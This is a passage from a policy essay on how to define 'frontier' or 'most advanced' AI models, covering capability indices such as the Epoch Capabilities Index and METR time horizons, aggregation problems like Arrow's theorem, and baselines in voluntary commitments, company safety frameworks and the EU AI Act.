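The weights have kept changing. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GDPval-AA 20% of the total, more than any other test. By September it had cut that to 10%, and version 5, from October, left GDPval-AA out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra scored 57 on version 5, four points more than in September.

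These changes make sense because old tests become too easy and private questions are harder for developers to train on. But a law with a threshold of "more than 53 on the Intelligence Index" would have changed its meaning within two months. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for following models over time on one scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI infers from the data how hard each benchmark is and how informative each result is, rather than using weights that somebody chose. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams.

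Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. For models at three levels of capability, the formula predicts these scores:

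| Model | ECI | Predicted on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Predicted on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 80% | 97% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to 145. It is nearly useless for comparing two models above 165, because both should score almost 100%.

The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. This works because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark and B and C on another, A and C can be compared through B. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

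The equation alone does not fix the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve by least squares. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model, and reports their average with a 90% credible interval. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The values below are from the summer of 2026.

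| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
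| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, about a point higher than in the table. Small shifts like this are normal because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so adding a model or benchmark can change existing scores.

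The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but assume for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. The errors varied systematically by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

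Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164 in software engineering. A regulator worried about automated programming would therefore pick a different leader from one who looked only at the overall index.

Measurement is least certain at the top of the scale. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor and has had more tests of suitable difficulty. Hard tests soon become easy for new models. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the most difficult benchmarks. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on it.

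### Time horizons and other rankings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that the model should complete half the time. METR runs a model on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve of roughly this form, where $\tau$ is the human time for a task, $H$ the model's horizon and $\beta$ how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

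$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log H - \log \tau)}}.$$

This is the ECI equation with human time in place of statistical difficulty, which makes the result easier to picture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean it had an even chance on each task of that length.

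The two scales generally agree. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But the scales can rank two similar models in opposite orders. *tdko's Shortform*, a running post on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's 2025 time horizons as 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. On the ECI, o3 scores higher, at 147.1 to Grok 4's 146.9.

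METR's scale is little help in comparing the leading models of late 2026. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even below 16 hours, the measurements rely partly on estimated task lengths, because METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

Other indices disagree about which model currently leads. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields they consider the most valuable for advanced AI, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

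Both rankings reflect real differences between the models. Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of its index to general knowledge and reasoning, where Fable 5.2 is strong, while GDPx has no directly comparable component. A court asked to name the "most advanced" model would have to decide which differences mattered.

Ranking first also shows little about what a model can do in absolute terms. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

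### How much one factor explains

An index is easier to defend if abilities rise and fall together. Psychologists commonly check this in people with factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among many test scores. Several researchers have applied it, or the related method of principal components, to language models.

*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard of open models and 88 from an older leaderboard, and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used roughly a hundred public models and found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%.

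Burnell and colleagues (2023) found in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* that three factors fitted the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a large first factor doesn't rule out others.

These percentages depend heavily on which models are in the sample. For example, if general ability varies among models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each model's particular strengths on a given test add independent variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, the general factor explains $10^2/(10^2+4^2)$, or 86% of the variance. If the sample includes only the leading models, and their general ability has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the share falls to $1.5^2/(1.5^2+4^2)$, about 12%, even though the tests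 are the same.

The numbers in this example are invented, but the effect is general. The published samples mix weak models with strong ones, and many entries on Ilić's larger leaderboard were variants of a few base models, so it had fewer than 1,232 independent cases. The studies are good evidence that one number can separate GPT-4 from a much smaller model, but weak evidence that it can separate Fable 5.2 from GPT-6.2 Astra.

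### Arrow's theorem and benchmarks

Some of the difficulty in combining tests is mathematical and would remain with perfect data. Suppose a rule said that the more powerful of two models is the one that wins on most tests, and that three models finished in this order:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Biology | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

If the model that wins more tests counts as more powerful, a comparison of three models may produce no leader. For example, model A could beat model B on two out of three tests, B could beat model C on two, and C could beat A on two. Each model would then be more powerful than one of its rivals and less powerful than the other.

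The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever replacement for majority voting avoids every such problem. Treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates. With three or more models, no method that uses only the order of the models on each test can meet all of the following conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking whatever the results.
- If every test puts x above y, so does the overall ranking.
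- The ranking of x and y depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test decides everything.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied this to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examining seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the individual tasks disagreed about the models, the more the overall ranking moved after changes that should not matter, such as adding another model to the comparison. Drafters would like an index that is broad enough to capture power in general and stable enough for companies to rely on, but these results suggest that a broader index is usually less stable.

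The theorem does not apply to dominance, because dominance can leave some pairs unranked. Nor does it apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of each difference as well as the order. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if nobody can say how a point on one test compares with a point on another. The weights in an index supply that comparison, but testing cannot establish that a point in biology is worth two in coding.

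The ECI compares models statistically and, as a result, does not meet the third condition. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so a new model's results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore the gap between two older models.

Arrow's theorem is also less of a problem for a named-model definition than for a frontier-relative one. If the baseline is GPT-4, the judge only has to compare each new system with GPT-4, and "better on most tests" always gives an answer. A covered model may lose on most tests to one that isn't covered, but nobody has to rank the whole field. A frontier-relative definition requires someone to find the leader first, and in a cycle like the one above there is no leader.

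### The same weights with different scores

Testers measure a model's weights together with instructions, tools, a time limit and often a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model act in repeated steps. All these methods nevertheless assign the score to the model alone.

*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys such additions, including better prompting, tool use and cheap fine-tuning, and estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as each. Most matched the effect of a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. A developer could therefore keep a model below a compute threshold and still get the performance of one well above it.

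Changing only how long a model thinks can reverse its ranking against another model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a reasoning setting that any customer could change. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, as reported by the news site Aigazine, it scored 73 at the highest setting and 67 at medium. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, so GPT-5.2 ranked above it at the highest setting and below it at medium.

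The ECI shows smaller but regular gains from OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer.

| Model | Standard ECI | Pro ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The last of these gains is more than three times the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

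Scores also depend on the harness. According to a post archived by The Code, GPT-6 Astra solved 59% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis's general index, which uses a minimal harness. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, it solved 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40% and 37% in the same two settings. Both models scored three points lower in Codex, so the gap between them stayed at 19 points. This suggests that a change of harness is unlikely to reverse the ranking of models that far apart.

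Testers also have to decide how to score a product that uses more than one model. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering certain requests, and testers could count these as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis recorded such a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score describes what a customer gets rather than what the weights could do without the safeguards.

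One way to settle these choices is to use each model's highest result across settings, as the ECI now does, according to Aigazine. This suits a rule about danger, since a criminal would also choose the best settings. But it slightly favours models tested in more ways, because the highest of ten noisy results tends to exceed the highest of two.

Another way to compare two models is to hold their cost equal. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the September index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. If both had been limited to $4 per task, Astra would probably have scored higher.

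Who measures the models can matter as much as the settings. Anthropic has adapted the code that Epoch AI uses for the ECI and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so a company and a regulator could both cite a capabilities index but mean different scales. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn more generally against testing one component in isolation and treating the result as a judgment of the whole system. A definition by comparison therefore has to specify the tools, settings and budget for both the model being tested and the baseline.

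### Large gaps and near ties

The intervals published with the ECI allow a rough estimate of how often a ranking would be right. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the probability that $x$ is more capable than $y$ is

$$P(C_x > C_y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat C_x - \hat C_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\hat C$ is a model's ECI, $s$ is the width of its 90% interval divided by 3.29, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

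| Comparison | ECI gap | Probability that the first is more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 | 0.3 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.9 | 63% |
| GPT-4 and Claude 2 | 6.7 | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 98% |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4 | 36.3 | Over 99.9% |

Claude 3 Opus, released eleven months after the original GPT-4, is the first model on Epoch AI's list to score above it, but on the evidence it is barely more likely than not that Claude 3 Opus was more capable. Claude Fable 5 is obviously more powerful than GPT-4, even without an index. It scores 36 points higher, and no reasonable choice of weights, harness or thinking time could close that gap.

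The calculation is crude. Recent models probably share some of their error because they are all far above the anchors, which would make the closer rankings among them somewhat more reliable than they appear in the table. The intervals leave out other errors. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more. If so, the real gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, is wider than 5.2 points.

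For two leading models with intervals like those of Fable 5 and Opus 5, a lead has to exceed about four points before the formula gives 95% confidence. At the recent pace of frontier progress, a gain of that size takes roughly four months. A rule with a smaller margin would often cover or exempt a model because of noise. A drafter could instead include every model within about four points of the top score in the baseline. At the end of July 2026, that baseline would have included seven models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

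## "Frontier" as a moving baseline in voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2026

During the six months the pause letter asked for, governments and AI companies mostly stopped naming GPT-4 and began to write about "frontier" models. This saved them from updating a model's name every year, but they never agreed on what the word meant. In November 2026, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues still found no single accepted definition in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*. They list definitions based on relative capability, danger and training compute, along with the view that the word is hype and distracts people from the harms AI already causes.

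*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, was an early attempt at a definition. It "loosely" defined frontier models as those that are "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition excludes near-copies of a leading model, because the concern was partly about new kinds of model, which researchers understand less well.

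The baseline in this definition is the average of a group of models, so somebody has to decide which models to include. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol average 161.7 on the ECI scores from summer 2026. If Kimi K3 and GPT-5 also count as "most capable", the average falls to 158.5. Shevlane and colleagues conceded in a footnote that "average capabilities" would also require many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

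Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues used the same word for models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". They called this "a dynamic category", but its boundary moves for different reasons. A model can leave the category because society has improved its defences or because researchers have learned that the risk was smaller than they feared, even if nobody has built a better model. The boundary should also fall over time when measured in compute, since better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with fewer operations. The paper suggested lowering a compute threshold by a formula tied to benchmark results, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. A frontier-relative baseline instead rises with each new leading model.

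Nobody could predict in 2023 which model would first become dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of state-of-the-art models might be. In practice, judging whether a model might be dangerous therefore meant comparing it with the best models of the day. They expected this to be temporary, because once evaluators had found a dangerous ability in some model, regulators could look for training runs likely to reproduce it, including runs well behind the state of the art.

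### Two baselines from the White House

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. The text, reprinted in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applies its commitments about particular models only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments included red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and public reports on each major new model's abilities and limits.

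This frontier-relative definition covers only systems more capable than the frontier, with no margin or lag. Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out that the promises did not apply to systems only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently not to narrower systems either (CNAS, 2023). The text supports two readings of "current". If it meant current at the time of each release, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to test its models. If it meant current in July 2023, the baseline was effectively a list of named models, and before long almost every serious new model would have been covered.

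In September a second group of companies made nearly the same promises with a different baseline. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models that are more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The baseline presumably changed because most of the new signatories were not competing with OpenAI to build the most powerful model, so the July wording would have imposed no obligations on them.

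Comparing each company with itself fixes that problem but treats equally capable models differently. Suppose one company's best model scores 40 on some index and another's scores 90. If each releases a new model that scores 60, only the weaker company has to red-team its model. This makes some sense if the danger lies in a company's inexperience, because the weaker company has never handled a model that good, but less if the danger lies in what the public can do with a model that scores 60.

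### "Match or exceed"

The definition of frontier AI that lasted came from the UK government. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published before the November summit at Bletchley Park, described frontier AI as general-purpose models that are good at many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Unlike the White House's July wording, this definition includes a model that only equals the leader. The government said it was still working to identify where the frontier was.

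Sixteen companies accepted almost the same phrase at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The text, reproduced as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, makes two small changes. It covers "models or systems", which includes a model together with its tools, and it drops the word "today's", so the baseline cannot be read as fixed in the autumn of 2023.

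The definition mattered more in Seoul than at Bletchley, because the companies made promises about everything it covered. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A final paragraph limits these promises to frontier AI. The signatories included IBM, Samsung Electronics and the Korean internet company Naver. None of the three was known for models that matched the best of 2024, so on a strict reading their promises may not have applied to anything they had built.

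The phrase is also close to circular, because frontier models are those that match the most advanced models, and the most advanced models are the ones at the frontier. Someone has to identify the most advanced models by an independent test, and the Seoul text specifies neither the test nor who would apply it. The plural is also ambiguous, since "the most advanced models" could mean the top two or the top ten, and a model that matches the tenth may be far less capable than the first.

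A definition can use a number instead of a comparison. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adopts the "match or exceed" wording and suggests in a footnote that a training compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, could make it operational. He notes that no existing model had used that much compute. That threshold would therefore have excluded the leading models, which the "match or exceed" wording includes.

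### Twelve months behind the leader

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, avoids a circular definition by adding a time threshold. *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar threshold for deciding which systems independent auditors should examine. Their frontier includes general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

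In the notation used earlier, with $t$ in months, the Forum's rule covers a model $x$ if

$$m(x) > \max\{\, m(y) : y \neq x,\ y \text{ widely deployed by } t - 12 \,\}.$$

If $M(s)$ is the state of the art in month $s$, the auditing rule covers $x$ if

$$m(x) \ge M(t - 12).$$

Both have a lag of 12 months and a margin of zero. The table applies different lags to six models at the end of July 2026, with the ECI as the metric. It takes OpenAI's o3 as the best model of July 2025 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best of July 2024.

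| Model | ECI | No lag (baseline 162.5) | 12-month lag (baseline 147.1) | 24-month lag (baseline 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | No | Covered | Covered |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | No | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | No | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | No | No | Covered |
| GPT-4 (original) | 126.2 | No | No | No |

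Without a lag, the "match or exceed" test depends on the 0.9-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5, which is well within the measurement error. With a 12-month lag, both score more than 14 points above the baseline, so nobody has to decide which one leads. The doubtful cases are then lower-scoring models, around GPT-5, where a mistake probably matters less. This is probably the best practical argument for a lag, and it would hold even if nobody cared about the older models that the lag brings in.

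Under either rule, a model stops counting as frontier once a better one has been out for a year. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scores 153.3 on the ECI, above GPT-5, so GPT-5 will lose its frontier status by December 2026 at the latest. Its developer has a year's notice of that date, which is more than any developer would have under a rule without a lag.

The Forum counts time from a model's wide deployment, so a model that a company uses only internally, or sells to a few selected customers, never enters the baseline. The "state of the art" in the auditing paper could include such models. If it does, and a laboratory had a much stronger private system a year ago, the baseline is higher than outsiders think, and some models that look like frontier models are not. An auditor would need confidential test results to know. The Forum's version is easier to check, although it does not specify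 how many customers make a deployment "wide".

The two definitions also serve different purposes. The Forum uses its definition for membership, and made it broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute. A company that wants to join has a reason to argue that its model qualifies. Brundage and colleagues use theirs to decide which companies should give auditors access, so a company may prefer not to meet it. Brundage and colleagues chose capability over compute or spending because it is more directly related to risk, but they acknowledge that the cruder measures are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

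### Followers, narrow models and changes of pace

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's abilities soon after the leader. Under "match or exceed", a follower six months behind is never at the frontier if the leader keeps improving. A definition with a 12-month lag includes that follower. But Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. A follower that takes 18 months falls outside even the lagged definitions. If the leader's model was dangerous when it came out, the follower's may be too, since it has the same abilities and perhaps weaker safeguards.

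A fixed lag gives defenders the same time to prepare for every danger, though some dangers take longer to prepare for than others. The omission is therefore defensible only for some of them. In 18 months, software companies may have fixed the flaws that the first model could find, but nobody can be very confident of protecting people against a new pathogen in that time.

An open-weight follower can be at the frontier and still fall outside the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Kimi K3, for example, passes the performance test in the table, but they limit their proposal to closed-weight models because open weights raise different problems of access and safeguards.

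All these definitions require general-purpose models, so they exclude narrow systems. The standard example is a drug-discovery system that researchers used to search for toxic molecules, which generated more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded such systems, arguing that anyone who sets out to build one has an obvious intention, which makes liability easier to establish, and that more targeted laws suit these systems better. A general-purpose model that someone could fine-tune into a dangerous narrow one would still count. The UK government put some narrow systems on the summit's agenda but kept them out of the definition.

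The auditing paper suggests adding separate thresholds for particular areas of risk, any one of which would bring a system into scope. These would probably have to be fixed rather than set relative to the best existing program, because a program that designs nerve agents does not become safer when a better one comes out.

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems would be in scope if benchmark scores rose more slowly, and that a speed-up would have the reverse effect. The ECI of the leading models has lately risen by about one point a month, so a 12-month lag covers models up to about 12 points behind the leader. If progress slowed to a quarter of that rate, the band would shrink to three points within a year, and a model as far behind as Kimi K3 would drop out. If the rate doubled, the band would widen to 24 points.

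This assumes that followers stay the same number of points behind. If they stay the same number of months behind, the pace makes no difference, because a developer eight months behind the leader is always inside a 12-month window. The better assumption depends on why progress slows. If everyone runs short of chips, the followers may slow down too and stay the same number of months behind. If the leader runs out of ideas, the followers may catch up, which could bring more models into scope.

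If progress stopped for a year, the two rules could give different results because they are worded differently. The auditing rule would cover every system that performed as well as the best one. The Forum's rule requires a model to outperform all others that have been out for 12 months, so if two such models tied for first place, neither would qualify and there would be no frontier models. An exact tie is unlikely on a finely graded scale, but quite possible on a benchmark where several models score 100%.

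Whether it is bad for old models to stop counting as "frontier" during a slowdown depends on the reason for watching the frontier. Brundage and colleagues stress that the newest systems are the least understood, and people would understand the existing ones better after a year of stagnation. But a slowdown doesn't change what the models can do, which is what matters if the concern is danger itself. The paper recommends that any threshold written into a rule be open to revision, and mentions that expert regulators could quickly exempt systems the rule covers by mistake. Exemptions can't, however, bring in a dangerous system that the rule misses.

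### A company's own last model

The largest developers also made comparisons in the safety policies they began publishing in 2023. These policies describe what a company will test for and what safeguards it will add if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, 2025), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

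Testing for dangerous abilities takes weeks of expert work, so each company needed a rule for when to repeat it. All three chose a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In the first versions, OpenAI was to test again after a twofold increase and Anthropic after a fourfold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed to test again after a sixfold increase. The baseline $b$ is the company's own last tested model, the metric is the logarithm of effective compute, and the margin is positive, whereas a lag resembles a negative margin.

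If a company's training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for the same performance every eight months, its effective compute grows by a factor of $5 \times 2^{12/8}$, or about 14, each year. It would then reach a trigger set at $k$ times its starting level after $12 \ln k / \ln 14$ months.

| Company, first version | Multiple | Margin (base-10 logarithm) | Approximate time to reach it |
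|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.30 | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 4 | 0.60 | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 0.78 | 8 months |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test models after every three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements, which add little compute. OpenAI also made major algorithmic breakthroughs a trigger for testing.

Engineers can calculate a compute multiple while a model is still in training. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended studying weaker models for early warnings and then testing at regular intervals during a large run, and a compute trigger is a simple way to set those intervals. Anderljung and colleagues suggested avoiding large jumps in capability by limiting new models to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model "known to be safe", adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Their multiple would have limited the next model's compute,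 whereas the companies used theirs only to decide when to test.

The baseline has to be the last model the company *tested*. If it were the last model trained, a company that had committed to test after a fourfold increase in effective compute could make three threefold increases in a row, reaching 27 times the original amount, without running a test. If the baseline is the last tested model, the second increase brings the total to nine times the baseline and triggers a test.

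Effective compute proved an awkward metric, for the reasons given earlier. Brundage and colleagues warn against tying rules to one particular use of computing power, because reinforcement learning and longer thinking are growing in importance. The companies moved towards judgements about capability. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but used it to define a model that was "notably more capable" in automated tests, with six months of accumulated fine-tuning as an alternative trigger. In its February 2025 revision, Google DeepMind describes regularly testing its most powerful models, and also those that might show an exceptional increase over earlier ones. OpenAI's April 2025 revision covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as agents that substantially advance what its systems can do.

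In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports due every three to six months, so its obligations now depend more on the calendar. OpenAI issued a further governance framework in 2026 that, according to CIO Dive, documents its measures against risks as California's AI act defines them. Much of this still relies on comparison with an earlier model, but with words such as "exceptional" and "substantial" in place of a number. The new wording better suits models that improve without more pretraining, but it makes it harder for an outsider to show that a company failed to run a required test.

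### When a rival goes first

Some policies also make a comparison with a competitor's model. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

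Google DeepMind recommends some measures for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite likewise separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do.

These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what the world already faces. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will not stop the attack and will only drive away customers, perhaps to the less careful rival. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones are put at a disadvantage and the public remains exposed to those with the weakest safety practices.

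The same reasoning affects how companies define danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of a "High" capability as one that would "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Both use existing danger as the baseline, so each dangerous model that somebody else releases makes the next one look less important.

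The argument is sound for a single company that takes the rest of the world as given, but less sound once several companies use it. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the chance of a disaster to 1.1 times its previous level, and every developer judges its own increase too small to matter. The final chance is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times what it was at the start, even though no company has broken its policy. Two developers can also cite each other. If the first weakens its safeguards because of the second, the second can cite the increased danger when it next revises its own.

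A second dangerous model may also add more risk than the argument allows for. An attacker banned by one company can go to the other, and can combine answers from both. In the benchmark results, leading models with the same overall score regularly beat each other on particular tasks, so the two models may have different strengths. "Comparable" in these clauses raises the same difficulties as "more powerful", and a company must also judge its rival's safeguards, mostly from the outside.

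The company also decides for itself whether its conditions are met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI only 25% for outside validation of its risk models, because an internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, approves them and outside experts are only consulted. Even an honest firm is a poor judge of whether its rival has justified a looser rule if the firm stands to gain from that rule. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is therefore valuable, because an announcement would at least give critics something to examine.

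These clauses are in tension with the Seoul commitments. In the text AGORA reproduces, the companies promise not to deploy a model whose risks exceed their thresholds, with no exception for what a competitor does. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, may use "other relevant risk factors" in doing so, and may change their approach later if they explain why. A company could therefore respond to a rival's release by raising its threshold and publishing its reasons, and still say it had kept its commitment.

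A clause about rivals gives a company more freedom when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues' baseline of models known to be safe creates the opposite incentive, because the company gains more freedom when evaluators clear a stronger model.

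## The EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

The EU AI Act is binding law and uses almost the same "match or exceed" wording that the UK government used for the Bletchley summit. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce those obligations and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

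Every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has some duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their developers, which the Act calls providers, must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act defines this class mainly by comparison with other models.

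### A moving definition with a fixed presumption

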